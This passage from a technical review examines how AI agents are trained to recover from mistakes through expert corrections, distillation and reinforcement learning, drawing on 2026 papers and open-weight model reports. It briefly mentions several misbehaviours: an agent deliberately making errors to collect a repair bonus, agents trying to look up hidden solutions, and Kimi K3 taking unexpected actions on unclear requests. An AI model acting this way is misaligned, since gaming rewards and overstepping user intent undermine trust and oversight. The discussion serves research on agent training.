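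Handover timing had a small effect. With equal amounts of data, the student solved 31.0% of problems when the expert took over in turns 0 to 6, and 32.6% when it took over in turns 16 to 30. The higher score for later handovers fits the covariate shift explanation, because the expert works from longer student-written records, but the difference is only eight problems.

It is also unclear whether the student learned to get out of loops. Among runs that ended without a submission, a language model judge attributed 50.0% to loops after training on pure demonstrations and 53.7% after training on the best mixture. The corrections evidently helped, but this analysis doesn't show that they taught the student to recover from the failure in the example.

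### Why training on its own successes hurt the student

Lauffer and colleagues also trained each student on its own unassisted runs, keeping only those that passed the tests. The smaller student improved little, if at all, and the larger one got much worse. This is surprising, because training a model on its own successes comes close to meeting the conditions under which plain cloning should be enough.

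Part of the explanation is that tests check only the final code. Some problems are so easy that an agent can solve them even after rereading the same file 20 times. Such a run passes the filter, and the model is trained to copy every rereading. Because these actions are nearly identical, they all reinforce the same behavior. The researchers removed runs that repeated an identical action three times in a row or used file-reading commands at least 20 times in a row. Only 3.6% of the larger student's runs met either condition, but keeping them lowered its score from 40.0% to 36.4%.

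More obviously, training on the student's turns in a corrected run would teach it to repeat its mistakes. If the expert rescues the agent that edited the wrong file, the tests pass, but the wrong edit is still in the record. Leaving the student's turns out of training made no difference to the smaller student, but it accounted for nearly all of the larger one's benefit from further training.

These explanations don't fully account for the harm from unaided successes. Those runs contained no expert rescue, and the researchers had removed repetitive ones there too. The student had previously learned from a much better agent, so copying its own work may have replaced good habits with worse ones. It also succeeded in only 36% of its attempts, so the filter discarded most of the situations it couldn't handle. Reinforcement learning can also use failed attempts, so this result doesn't show that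 all training on an agent's own attempts is harmful.

### Mixing student and teacher turn by turn

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, from May 2026, stays closer to DAgger. At each turn, a random draw determines whether the student or the teacher acts, and the student trains on the teacher's label either way. If the student edits the formatting file, the teacher's label for that turn might be to open the time-zone file, and its label for the next turn might be to undo the edit.

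The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model. The researchers compared turn-by-turn mixing with four alternatives. One was a single handover in the style of AggreVaTe, in which the teacher also labeled the student's turns. Another was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each task several times and learns to favor the better attempts. The scores cover the 466 SWE-bench Verified problems that the researchers could run.

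| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT on successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Single handover to the teacher | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Turn-by-turn mixing solved about 18 more problems than on-policy distillation at the smaller size and 17 more at the larger. It also did best on 100 problems held back from the training collection, though at the smaller size it led by just one problem.

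The researchers then let the smaller student work alone and measured its reverse KL from the teacher in the states it reached. With SFT, the reverse KL fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With turn-by-turn mixing, it stayed near 0.10. The researchers take the rebound as a sign of covariate shift, since SFT trains only on states from the teacher's runs. But the SFT student went through the same 684 runs three times, while the mixing method collected up to 512 new runs in each of five rounds, so overfitting to a small dataset could also have caused the rebound.

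The types of failure changed as well. Claude Opus 4.7, acting as judge, sorted the unsuccessful submissions by cause. The student had edited the wrong file in 23.8% of them after SFT, 19.7% after turn-by-turn mixing and 15.7% after training with a single handover. Errors that stopped the code from running fell from 20.3% after SFT to 15.9% after mixing. The paper also reports fewer loops among runs that ended without a submission, but each trained model had only about ten such runs, too few for a reliable comparison.

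The teacher acted more often than the name DAgger suggests. It took every turn in the first round, 80% of turns in the second and 60% in the remaining three. At 60%, the student's runs of consecutive turns average 1.7 turns, and the chance that it takes all of the next five turns is 1%. If the student edited the wrong file, the teacher would soon take over, before the student had written many turns of mistaken reasoning. The training data therefore contain many small corrections, but few states like the one after 29 wasted turns.

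### Guarantees, cost and the reach of the evidence

Neither design keeps DAgger's guarantee. The proof requires the expert's share of control to approach zero, but here it never falls below 60%. Lauffer and colleagues use one round of handovers, and the student doesn't reach the states after a handover by itself. Even the part of the record that the student produced becomes out of date as it learns. They suggest repeating the process, which would bring it closer to DAgger.

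The designs use the teacher's effort differently. Suppose a run takes 60 turns and the teacher takes over after 20. The teacher reads the first 20 turns once, then writes 40 actions, and the software carries out all of them. In turn-by-turn mixing with a 60% share for the teacher, the teacher writes 60 actions, but the software carries out only about 36. The student gets more labels, including labels for its own mistakes, but nobody finds out whether the other 24 actions would have worked. If the teacher also misjudges the date problem and keeps editing the formatting file, a failed test will remove that run from Lauffer's data, whereas the mixing method keeps any run that ends in a valid submission, even if the code doesn't work.

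Lauffer also warns that querying an expert at every step can require the model to process the whole record again each time. A single handover avoids most of this reprocessing. Both designs can use a closed model as the teacher, one that provides text but not token probabilities, because the student trains on the teacher's actions by ordinary SFT.

The evidence from these two papers is narrow. They test only software repair, with students of 4 to 32 billion parameters and no reported repeats of the main training runs. The comparison with reinforcement learning is particularly weak. GRPO trained on 293 tasks of moderate difficulty, while the other methods drew on 2,338. The student made plenty of attempts under GRPO, about 7,000 in total, but it rarely succeeded. An agent that already solves most of its tasks would give reinforcement learning far more successful attempts to learn from.

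### How long the teacher should stay in control

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) tests expert corrections in three other settings: answering questions by searching Wikipedia, household tasks described in text, and command-line work. It also counts everything the teacher writes, including failed runs that the filter discards. It starts with a student already trained on full demonstrations and compares ways to use more of the teacher's time.

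Short corrections gave better value than more demonstrations. On the Wikipedia questions, the benefit leveled off after two or three teacher turns. On the household tasks, five turns worked better than one and used 22% fewer teacher tokens than letting the teacher finish the task, with little loss of accuracy. Without filtering by outcome, short corrections beat the best student trained only on demonstrations and reduced the teacher's cost by 20% on the Wikipedia questions and 83% on the command-line tasks.

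The date example suggests why a few turns might be enough. One teacher action could undo the wrong edit, but the student would still need to find and repair the time-zone file. Once the file is repaired, the teacher is mostly showing how to finish a task that is back on course, which ordinary demonstrations already cover. In the Wikipedia task, the teacher's successful continuations of failed student runs gave similar accuracy to filtered continuations of all runs, at 30% lower cost.

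In the same paper, reinforcement learning matched short corrections on the Wikipedia questions only at four to six times the cost of data collection and training. On the household tasks, on-policy distillation still scored below short corrections, which took 0.67 hours of GPU time, even after 9.9 hours. These results support using corrections beyond software repair, but with less correction than Lauffer and colleagues used.

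*PivotOPD* (2026) has the teacher look for the turn where a run went wrong. The teacher names a better action for that turn and recovery actions from the state the mistake created. For the date problem, the student would learn both to choose the time-zone file and to undo its edit if it chose the wrong file. In 77.8% of failed household runs, at least one turn the teacher picked was within one turn of the independently identified mistake, at least twice the rate for randomly chosen turns.

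Large disagreements between teacher and student are a poor guide to where help is useful. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Is Not Enough*, restored an agent to an earlier state and let the student continue twice, once with a one-sentence hint from the teacher and once without. They compared the next three turns by the probability the teacher assigned to them. The hint brought no improvement in 37% of 286 such pairs. Only a third of runs had their greatest disagreement at the turn where a hint helped most. For example, a student and teacher may disagree strongly about which search command to use when either command would find the file.

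Sun and colleagues' method trains on a hint only if it improves the student's later turns. Over five repeats, a student with 1.7 billion parameters solved 47.9% of household tasks with this method and 36.4% with ordinary on-policy distillation. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the student's success rate rose from 14.3% to 16.9%, but its average progress score fell from 42.1 to 35.8.

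Their comparisons also cast doubt on the value of mixing in teacher turns. Guided-OPD is a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher takes some turns and gradually withdraws. It raised a 4-billion-parameter student's success rate on household tasks from 42.8% to 46.1%, but with another pair of models, it lowered the rate on one set of those tasks from 40.4% to 22.3%. This suggests that shared control can fail with an unsuitable pair of models, though it doesn't directly contradict the software results, because Guided-OPD scores the student's tokens instead of training it on the teacher's actions.

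*DTDD* (2026) gives the teacher control only when it and the student differ beyond a threshold, much as a robot-gated method calls for human help. The teacher took control 90.2% of the time at first and almost never by the end, though it returned when disagreement briefly rose later in training. In a single training run, the method's best success rate on household tasks was 81.3%, compared with 76.5% for ordinary on-policy distillation. *DTDD* relies on disagreement, the signal that Sun and colleagues found unreliable, but uses it to decide when the teacher acts, not which corrections will help most.

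Like the earlier work on long answers, *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) found that a teacher solved fewer reasoning problems when it had to continue a student's attempt (53.7%) than when it started from the beginning (57.8%). *SAGE-OPD* (2026) argues that an agent's early mistakes can lead to histories where the teacher is unreliable, so giving every turn equal weight can harm the student. This supports giving short corrections soon after a mistake. A teacher that scores well on complete tasks may still give bad advice to an agent that has already changed the wrong file.

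### Learning from a closed teacher

*ActionOPD* (2026) adapts on-policy distillation to closed teachers. It queries the teacher for the action to take in a state the student has reached, then trains the student to make the same decision in its own words. This raised the average over four benchmarks by 3.3 to 6.9 points in every pairing tested. The results were competitive with learning from the teacher's own runs, but the paper doesn't claim a decisive advantage.

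*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared ActionOPD and four other methods for closed teachers across 640 tasks. A 4-billion-parameter student averaged 45.3% before training. It reached 47.2% with the method from *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* (2026), which trains on the teacher's continuation of text the student began. It reached 51.2% with ActionOPD and 54.2% with reinforcement learning without a teacher. On the 128 coding tasks, none of the five closed-teacher methods improved on the untrained student, whereas reinforcement learning raised the student's score from 27.3% to 32.0%. GRPO's near failure in the software study was therefore not a general result.

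Luo and colleagues let the student decide when to ask a stronger model for advice. The agent with the date problem might ask whether a one-day error is more likely to come from formatting or time zones. If the attempt succeeds, the software saves a record of it, including the advice. The student later tries the task alone and learns by self-distillation, in which the teacher is also given the successful record. Together with reinforcement learning, this raised the student's unaided average to 59.8%.

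When Luo and colleagues instead trained the student to copy its own responses from the successful conversations, it averaged 55.4%. Scoring fresh attempts worked better than copying old ones, although copying did not cause the sharp loss that Lauffer and colleagues saw. Replacing the teacher's replies with replies from another task lowered the average to 54.6%, level with reinforcement learning alone, so the advice had to fit the task to help. All of these results come from one teacher and students with at most 9 billion parameters.

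*The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a more controlled study of models trained from scratch on artificial tasks in which agents combine items according to fixed recipes. On-policy distillation from a teacher improved planning over a wider range of task lengths and data quality than GRPO did. But when the teacher used recipes the student had never learned, training could damage the student's existing knowledge without fully replacing it. Corrections about how to work through a problem may transfer more easily than corrections that rely on facts the student lacks.

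### How far demonstrations can go

Some recent systems combine demonstrations and corrections. *MobileLLM-R2* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 2.5-billion-parameter student agent on a teacher's completions, which started either at the beginning of a task or from an intermediate state the student had reached. The agent solved 30.9% of SWE-bench Verified, 15.3 percentage points more than the next best model of up to 7.3 billion parameters in the comparison. The team also redesigned the model's earlier training, so this result doesn't show how much the corrections contributed.

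Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, did nearly as well with demonstrations alone. Their teacher, GPT-5.6 Luna, solved 88.2% of SWE-bench Verified, but its full reasoning was hidden. They ran it eight times on each of 500 separate training tasks and kept the 2,970 runs that succeeded. They trained a Qwen3 student with 4 billion parameters on the teacher's actions, leaving the space for reasoning empty. To limit forgetting, they also trained the student to stay close to its original behavior on unrelated prompts. After training, the student reasoned in its own way before acting.

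Its score rose from 2.7% to 18.0%, and adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning to the training data raised it to 27.8%. A student with 32 billion parameters went from 5.8% to 35.2% with the same method. The smaller student's 27.8% is slightly above the 27.3% that turn-by-turn mixing achieved at that size, but the comparison is loose because the studies used different versions of Qwen3, different agent software and very different teachers.

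The quality and number of demonstrations probably mattered a lot. The best version of the smaller student solved only 15.1% when trained on 250 runs from a weaker, open teacher. The software study that favored turn-by-turn mixing trained its SFT student on 684 successful runs, so a larger set from a stronger teacher might have narrowed the gap.

This result also makes measurements of drift harder to interpret. The record of earlier turns contained no reasoning during training, but in use it contained all of the student's own reasoning. Nearly every state after the first turn therefore looked different from those in training, yet the student still performed much better than before. The right action can be the same even when two records differ greatly. Kopiczko and colleagues didn't add corrections, so a few continuations from the student's own mistakes might have raised its score further.

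## What recovery training the leading agents receive

Expert corrections require a teacher that knows what to do in the states an agent gets itself into, but reinforcement learning (RL) does not. The agent attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. The agent produces every attempt itself, so it trains in its own states, which addresses the covariate shift of behavior cloning. *Kimi Researcher*, Moonshot AI's description of how it trained a research agent, gives this as one reason to prefer RL to SFT. It adds that SFT data are tied to particular versions of the agent's tools.

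RL is weak as recovery training because it can reward a recovery only if the agent happens to find one, and because a single result at the end doesn't show which step made the difference.

### Recoveries that happen by chance

The basic method, called *policy gradient*, moves the network's parameters in the direction

average over attempts of (R − b) × Σ ∇ log π(action | state).

The sum runs over every step of the attempt. R is the reward, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The term ∇ log π(action | state) is the change in the parameters that would make that action more probable in that state. The baseline b is often the average reward of a group of attempts at the same task, so training favors attempts that score above the group's average and discourages the rest. GRPO uses this baseline and usually divides the difference between the reward and the average by the spread of rewards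 in the group.

Suppose an agent always starts the date problem by editing the wrong file, and recovers in 1 attempt out of 100. A group of 8 attempts has a 1 − 0.99^8, or 7.7%, chance of containing at least one recovery. In the other 92.3% of groups, every attempt fails, so every reward equals the group average and the agent learns nothing. With groups of 32, the chance of at least one recovery rises to 27.5%. An expert who labeled the agent's states could show it how to recover in every attempt.

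When a group of 8 contains one recovery, the average reward is 1/8. Each action in the successful attempt gets a weight of +7/8, and each action in the seven failures gets −1/8. The wrong edit appears in all eight attempts, so its weights add up to zero. The step that repaired the code appears only in the successful attempt, so it gets +7/8. Comparing attempts therefore separates the repair from the mistake, but it gives the same +7/8 to anything else unique to that attempt, such as rereading a file for no reason. The agent needs many such groups to tell a useful step from an irrelevant one, and at these odds only one group in 13 contains a success.

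The balance changes as the agent improves. Suppose that four of the eight attempts choose the right file and succeed, while the other four choose the wrong one and only one of them recovers. The average reward is now 5/8. Choosing the right file gets a total weight of +1.5, choosing the wrong one gets −1.5, and the repair gets +0.375. Training now pushes the agent four times as hard to avoid the error as to repair it. Developers would usually want that, but it means the agent gets less practice at recovering from an error as the error becomes rarer.

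Successful attempts are rarer on long tasks. In the earlier example of a 1,000-step task with a 1% chance of a permanent mistake at each step, hardly any attempt succeeds, so RL has almost nothing to reinforce. If that chance is 0.2%, about 13.5% of attempts succeed, and 69% of groups of 8 contain at least one success. RL on long tasks therefore works only for an agent that already avoids or repairs most of its errors. *Long-MDR* (2026) reports this problem in training a research agent over more than 75 turns of tool use. After SFT, the agent was still unreliable, and its reward rose slowly because it received only a single reward at the end of each long run. The method therefore starts with on-policy distillation from a stronger teacher, and allows more turns as training progresses.

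### Learning from somebody else's mistakes

Early evidence against the simpler approach of fine-tuning a model on collected examples of mistakes followed by corrections came from Google DeepMind. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) gave a model two attempts at each math problem and tried to teach it to repair the first answer in the second. They fine-tuned it on pairs in which a wrong answer from the original model came before a right one. As training continued, the model got better at correcting the original model's answers but worse at correcting its own new ones. Fine-tuning had changed the mistakes the model made, so they no longer matched the recorded ones, which is covariate shift in a task with only two steps.

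Ordinary RL over both attempts failed in a different way, because the model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged. The researchers' method, SCoRe, first trains the second attempt while keeping the first close to what the original model would write, so that there are still mistakes to correct. It then trains both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse. Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 11.2 percentage points lower on its second attempt than on its first, because it changed many right answers to wrong ones. After the training, it scored 4.4 points higher on its second attempt than on its first.

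SCoRe rewards recovery itself, which is risky in longer tasks. If an agent earned one point for finishing and half a point for each error it repaired, its best strategy would be to deliberately make errors it knew how to repair, and then repair them.

Later work showed that a model can learn to correct itself without such a bonus. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental model released in January 2025, with rewards only for correct answers and proper formatting. During training, it started pausing partway through solutions to reconsider. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that the model DeepSeek started from already did this occasionally. RL seems to have made an existing behavior more common, as we would expect from the policy gradient.

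Developers still train on recorded corrections, though. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes SFT on agent transcripts that include mistakes. The mistakes stay in the model's context but don't count toward the training loss, so the model learns to produce the correction without learning to produce the error. Lauffer and colleagues left their student's turns out of training for the same reason. The mistakes in recorded transcripts still come from other models or earlier versions of the same model, so the problem that Kumar and colleagues identified remains. After SFT, Z.ai trained GLM-5 with RL on the model's own attempts.

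### What the open-weight developers disclose

The best evidence on how developers train agents comes from reports on *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. Several of these reports describe a similar sequence. The developer makes copies of one model and trains each copy to specialize in one domain, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. A single student model then attempts tasks from every domain, and the specialists score its tokens.

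*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a final student distilled from more than ten teachers, each a specialist in an area such as mathematics, coding or agent tasks. This distillation replaced a mixed-task RL stage used to train the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Moonshot AI used nine teachers for Kimi K3, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, an analysis of the company's technical report. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, lists five specialists, including one for software engineering and one for command-line work.

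*IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line agents, describes four teachers that stay fixed while the student trains. One specializes in long coding and cybersecurity tasks, another in working with different agent programs, and the other two in user experience and general agent work. The teacher for each task's domain scores the student's attempt.

GLM-5's developers trained it in a different order, with RL for reasoning, then for agent tasks, then for general use. Each stage could damage what the model had learned in an earlier one, so they finished with on-policy distillation, using versions of the model saved after earlier stages as teachers. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes such a teacher as "a memory of a previous training stage".

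The table compares the four models with the fullest descriptions. "Dense correction" means feedback on individual tokens or steps.

| Model | Own states visited | Dense correction at those states | Recovery rewarded | Longest training episode | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | Disclosed: in RL and distillation | Disclosed: comparison with a specialist's probabilities for every possible token | Inferred: through the reward for the whole attempt | Inferred: up to 1 million tokens | *DeepSeek-V4* |
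| Kimi K3 | Disclosed: in RL and distillation | Disclosed: a specialist's score for each token | Inferred: through the reward for the whole attempt, within a token budget | Disclosed: about 1 million tokens | *Kimi K3* (2026); *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* |
| IQuest-Q1 | Disclosed: in RL and distillation | Disclosed: a specialist's score for each token | Inferred: through the final result and some rewards for progress | Inferred: up to 512,000 tokens | *IQuest-Q1* |
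| GLM-5 | Disclosed: in RL and distillation | Disclosed in general, inferred for agent tasks: an earlier version's score for each token | Inferred: through the final result | Inferred: up to about 200,000 tokens | *GLM-5* |

The episode length for Moonshot AI comes from the abstract of its technical report, which mentions RL for agents at a million tokens. DeepSeek built its training system to handle sequences that long, but its actual training attempts may have been shorter. The figures for IQuest-Q1 and GLM-5 are the longest text lengths their developers mention for earlier stages of training.

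DeepSeek tested its agents with limits of 500 steps and 512,000 tokens. At that ratio, a million tokens would be about 1,000 steps. This is far more than the 60 to 80 turns in the academic studies of expert corrections, so those studies provide little evidence of how well such corrections work at the lengths developers now train on.

The entries on recovery are all inferences. An agent that makes a mistake, repairs it and passes the tests gets the same reward as one that never made the mistake, and a higher reward than one that failed. IQuest-Q1 also gets rewards for parts of a long attempt, but only where a program can measure progress. It could therefore be rewarded soon after it gets a test it broke to pass again, although the report doesn't say whether this happens.

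Other developers can add further training to an open-weight model. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes RL on software tasks for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a recent model in Alibaba's Qwen series. The training allowed up to 131,072 tokens per attempt and used about 1,000 attempts per update, with one machine for training and three for running the agent. An agent based on a Qwen model may therefore have had recovery training that would not appear in Alibaba's own report. The paper does not show how Alibaba itself trained the model.

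### What the specialists can teach

The final distillation resembles DAgger, except that a DAgger expert already knows how to recover, while these specialists had to learn how through RL. If no copy of the model found a way out of a situation, no teacher's scores can guide the student to one. Distillation mainly passes each specialist's recoveries to one student that learns from all of them.

These teachers have an advantage over an unrelated stronger model because they started from the same model as the student. They probably made similar mistakes during training and learned to continue from them, so their scores should be more reliable after the student makes a mistake. This may be why the method works for these developers, despite evidence that a teacher's scores become less useful as the student's text moves away from what the teacher would write.

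The form of the feedback still limits what the student can learn. In the earlier example, a student writes "So" with probability 90%, "Thus" with 9.99% and "Wait" with 0.01%. Suppose the teacher gives "Wait" 98% and the other two 1% each. The rate at which training raises the student's raw score for "Wait" is

p_student × (log(p_teacher / p_student) + reverse KL).

This comes to 0.0001 × (9.19 + 4.28), or about 0.0013. Training the student to predict the teacher's token in the same state would instead give a rate of p_teacher − p_student, or about 0.98, roughly 700 times as large.

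DeepSeek compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every possible token, because scoring only the sampled token made training noisy and often unstable. The full comparison removes that noise, but the average push toward "Wait" is still only 0.0013, so a recovery that the student almost never tries remains hard to teach with reverse KL. SFT on the specialists' successful attempts would teach it faster, if those attempts contain the same kind of mistake.

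Developers disagree about which of these two methods to use at the end. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Step 3.5 Flash and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 learned from their specialists by SFT. The researchers, mostly at Apple, trained specialists from four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and compared ways of merging them. One set of specialists covered household tasks, online shopping and database queries, all of which involve many turns. SFT used only the specialists' successful attempts.

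With careful tuning, SFT and on-policy distillation reached almost the same accuracy, but on-policy distillation took 23 times as many GPU hours on those three tasks. Changing the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, shifted SFT's validation score by up to 11.3 percentage points. Xie and colleagues also revisited four published comparisons that had favored on-policy distillation. In each case, the gap shrank when they tuned both methods and trained SFT only on successful attempts.

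This is good evidence that the last stage doesn't always need training on the student's own states. It also fits the theory of when cloning is enough, since a student that starts as a copy of its teachers should be able to represent what they do. The specialists had already been trained with RL in their own states, so the final student could learn some of their recoveries from recordings.

On-policy distillation's one advantage was on unrelated tests, where the average score of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the three agent tasks rose by 0.6 points, compared with a fall of 2.0 points with SFT. The experiments used small models and tasks much shorter than a million tokens. If a small rate of disagreement matters more over 1,000 steps than over 30, we can't infer from a tie in these tests which method is better for the largest agents.

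### Attempts that training cuts short or leaves out

A recovery takes extra steps, so attempts that contain one tend to be longer. Several practical features of RL make long attempts less likely to count toward training.

A computing cluster may interrupt an agent mid-attempt. If the system restarts every unfinished attempt, short attempts are more likely to finish, and the model learns to write shorter ones. DeepSeek points out this bias and avoids it by saving each token as the model writes it, so an interrupted attempt can continue where it stopped. Moonshot AI's system pauses slow attempts and resumes them in the next round of training. It can save the state of an agent's virtual machine in 133 milliseconds and restore it in 49.

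GLM-5's developers run attempts and updates in parallel, so the model may change several times during a long attempt, and different versions can write different parts of it. They discard an attempt if the oldest version involved is too far behind the current one. They also ignore individual tokens whose probability has changed too much since the agent wrote them. Both rules keep the training close to on-policy, but the first is most likely to remove very long attempts, which may well be the ones in which the agent had the most to recover from.

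Token budgets can have a similar effect. Kimi K3's specialists got a reward of −1 if they exceeded the budget for a problem, and the developers lowered the budget to train the versions that reason less. An agent that repairs its mistake but goes over the budget therefore gets a lower reward than if it had given up early. IQuest-Q1's rewards also penalize unnecessary computation, though this presumably doesn't apply to useful repairs.

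Some attempts fail for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a crash in the simulated computer it works on. GLM-5's developers exclude these attempts from training, and IQuest-Q1's developers do the same when the fault is in the environment or the surrounding software. Training on them would teach the model to avoid good actions. But excluding them also means that the agent gets no training signal when it fails to work around a fault it could have handled.

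IQuest-Q1's developers also exclude repetitive attempts from distillation, which keeps the teachers from reinforcing loops. But the student then gets no feedback from its teachers when it repeats itself, which is one of the states where an agent most needs help. The developers acknowledge that the finished model may "repeat failed attempts". We can't tell whether the exclusion contributed to this, because they don't report a comparison without it.

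They do, however, create some of the agent's training tasks by inserting faults into working environments, so the agent starts in a faulty environment. This resembles the noise that DART adds, except that nobody matches the faults to the agent's own errors. When the software blocks an agent from looking up a hidden solution, it also explains why and lets the agent continue, so the agent practices changing course after being blocked.

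### Earlier reasoning in the agent's input

Current agents often keep a complete record of their reasoning. Kimi K3 was trained with its earlier reasoning in its input, DeepSeek-V4 keeps all of it during sessions that use tools, and GLM-5 can do the same in coding sessions. The GLM-5 report notes that Claude models have worked this way since Opus 4.5. An agent that keeps its reasoning doesn't have to work everything out again, but it also keeps the reasoning that led to any mistakes.

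Sinha and colleagues offered two explanations for why thinking models avoid self-conditioning. If these models avoid it because they don't see their earlier reasoning, an agent that keeps its reasoning has lost this protection. If they avoid it because of RL, the protection should remain, and more RL on long attempts might strengthen it.

*Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's announcement of the model, describes a failure that looks like covariate shift. Output quality "may become highly unstable" if K3 takes over a session that another model started, or if the surrounding software leaves out K3's earlier reasoning. The company therefore advises users not to switch to K3 in the middle of a session. K3 trained extensively on its own attempts, which covers the states it reaches by itself, but users can still put it in others. A record written by another model is unfamiliar to K3 even if it contains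 no mistakes.

The announcement also warns that K3 can act too readily. Because its training emphasized long and difficult tasks, it may make decisions the user didn't expect when it meets a small problem or an unclear request. A reward for finishing the task could encourage this, since it gives no credit for stopping to ask. A DAgger expert could label "ask the user" as the correct action in such a state.

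Developers can also change the agent's record instead of training the agent to cope with it. In GLM-5's search tasks, the software removes tool results more than five rounds old. This raised the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, from 55.3% to 62.0%. Kimi K3 gained much less from a similar measure, scoring 91.2% when the software shortened the record at 300,000 tokens and 90.4% when the record could grow to a million. Training on very long attempts may partly explain the smaller gain, but K3 also has a different architecture and makes fewer errors overall.

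### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Public statements by the largest closed developers show that they also train models on the models' own attempts. When OpenAI introduced its coding agent Codex in May 2025, it said that it had trained the agent with RL on real coding tasks in a variety of environments, partly so that it would keep running tests until they passed. An agent trained this way makes changes, sees them fail and tries again, so its successful attempts should include many recoveries. In November 2025, OpenAI announced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it had trained to continue a task after summarizing a record of its work that had grown too long.

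Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 mentions RL in environments that require several actions and tool use. Anthropic's researchers used some of the company's own RL coding environments in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025).

These statements are at least about a year old, and all three companies have since released much stronger models. They show that the companies trained on states the learner itself reached, but not how long the attempts were or whether a teacher scored individual steps. A reasonable guess is that training episodes have grown longer since then, because the agents now finish much longer tasks.

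We can't infer the amount of recovery training from test scores, because model size, data and the quality of the tasks also affect them. On SWE-Marathon, Moonshot AI reports 42.0% for Kimi K3, 39.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 35.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, all models from the middle of 2026. K3's published recipe was evidently good enough for it to compete with closed models on that test. IQuest-Q1 had a similar recipe, but scored 22.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 53.9% for Claude Opus 5.

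### How much of DAgger is present

All four open-weight models in the table were trained in states they reached themselves, which is the most important part of DAgger, and the closed developers have described doing this too. Training also alternates between running the agent and updating it, as in DAgger. An agent that only copies recorded demonstrations is therefore a poor model of how today's leading agents learn.

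The agents receive only partial expert supervision. In the RL stages, nobody shows the agent what it should have done. In the final distillation, a teacher scores every token, but its scores reflect only the recoveries that the specialists found or that appeared in their earlier data, so no guarantee like DAgger's applies.

The leading agents are mostly trained without a growing dataset like DAgger's. DAgger can keep every example because an expert's label stays correct however the learner changes. In RL, the weight on an action depends on how the rest of the attempt went under the policy at the time, so old attempts soon stop being useful and developers discard them. The agent can then forget what it learned. GLM-5's final distillation restores skills lost this way, and training separate specialists partly avoids the loss. Both methods preserve old skills in saved models instead of saved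 examples.

IQuest-Q1's developers use a process closer to DAgger's loop. After one long task produced 35 errors, an agent based on the model examined 6,054 tool calls. It found that most of the training data used a single format for tool calls, so the model failed on unfamiliar formats. The agent then prepared more varied data, and the developers approved a new training run of 939 GPU hours. The learner's failures determined what went into the next dataset, with people checking the plan. The developers also use patterns from anonymized records of real use to create new tasks. Unlike DAgger, which labels every state the learner visits, this process corrects weaknesses that somebody has noticed.

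Published descriptions of training leave unclear how much practice the leading agents get at recovering from mistakes. To measure this, one would need a sample of training attempts and four figures: the share of attempts that contained a serious mistake, the share of those that the agent repaired, the time the repairs took, and how often the teachers' advice was right in the states that followed a mistake. A developer that stores its training attempts could calculate the first three, but outsiders can't infer them from a finished model, because the same ability to recover could have come from RL, recorded corrections or pretraining.

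## How well agents recover, and where recovery is hard to train

Outsiders can't inspect an agent's training attempts, but they can test how the finished agent handles errors. Such tests measure four things. The *error rate* is the share of steps or runs that contain a mistake. *Noticing* means the agent mentions the mistake or acts to correct it. *Recovery* means the agent removes the mistake's effects. *Final success* means the run passes the task's own tests, however many mistakes it contains.

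An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. If it pays a bill twice and the tests only check for a payment, the run succeeds even though the agent noticed and repaired nothing. Another agent might cancel the second payment but run out of steps before finishing the task. *ParaRecover* (2026), a benchmark built mostly on artificial tool errors, found a similar gap in models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. More than 89% of their plans could still complete the task, but their average scores on the benchmark, which examines how agents locate and repair errors, were below 70.

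### Errors of the agent's own making

Small models repair few of their own mistakes. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) collected ordinary runs by Qwen3-8B on two tests of tool use. In BFCL, the agent fulfills a series of requests by calling functions. In τ²-bench, it serves a simulated customer and must follow company rules. A stronger model marked each clear error and checked whether a later step repaired it.

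| | BFCL | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one error | 79.4% | 96.0% |
| Steps that contain an error | 16.3% | 28.7% |
| Erroneous steps later repaired | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Runs with errors in which the agent repaired them all | 18.0% | 3.4% |

The agent repaired about the same share of its errors on both tests, but it rarely repaired all of them on τ²-bench, where it made more errors. If an agent has a 17.5% chance of repairing each error independently and makes two errors, it will repair both only 3% of the time.

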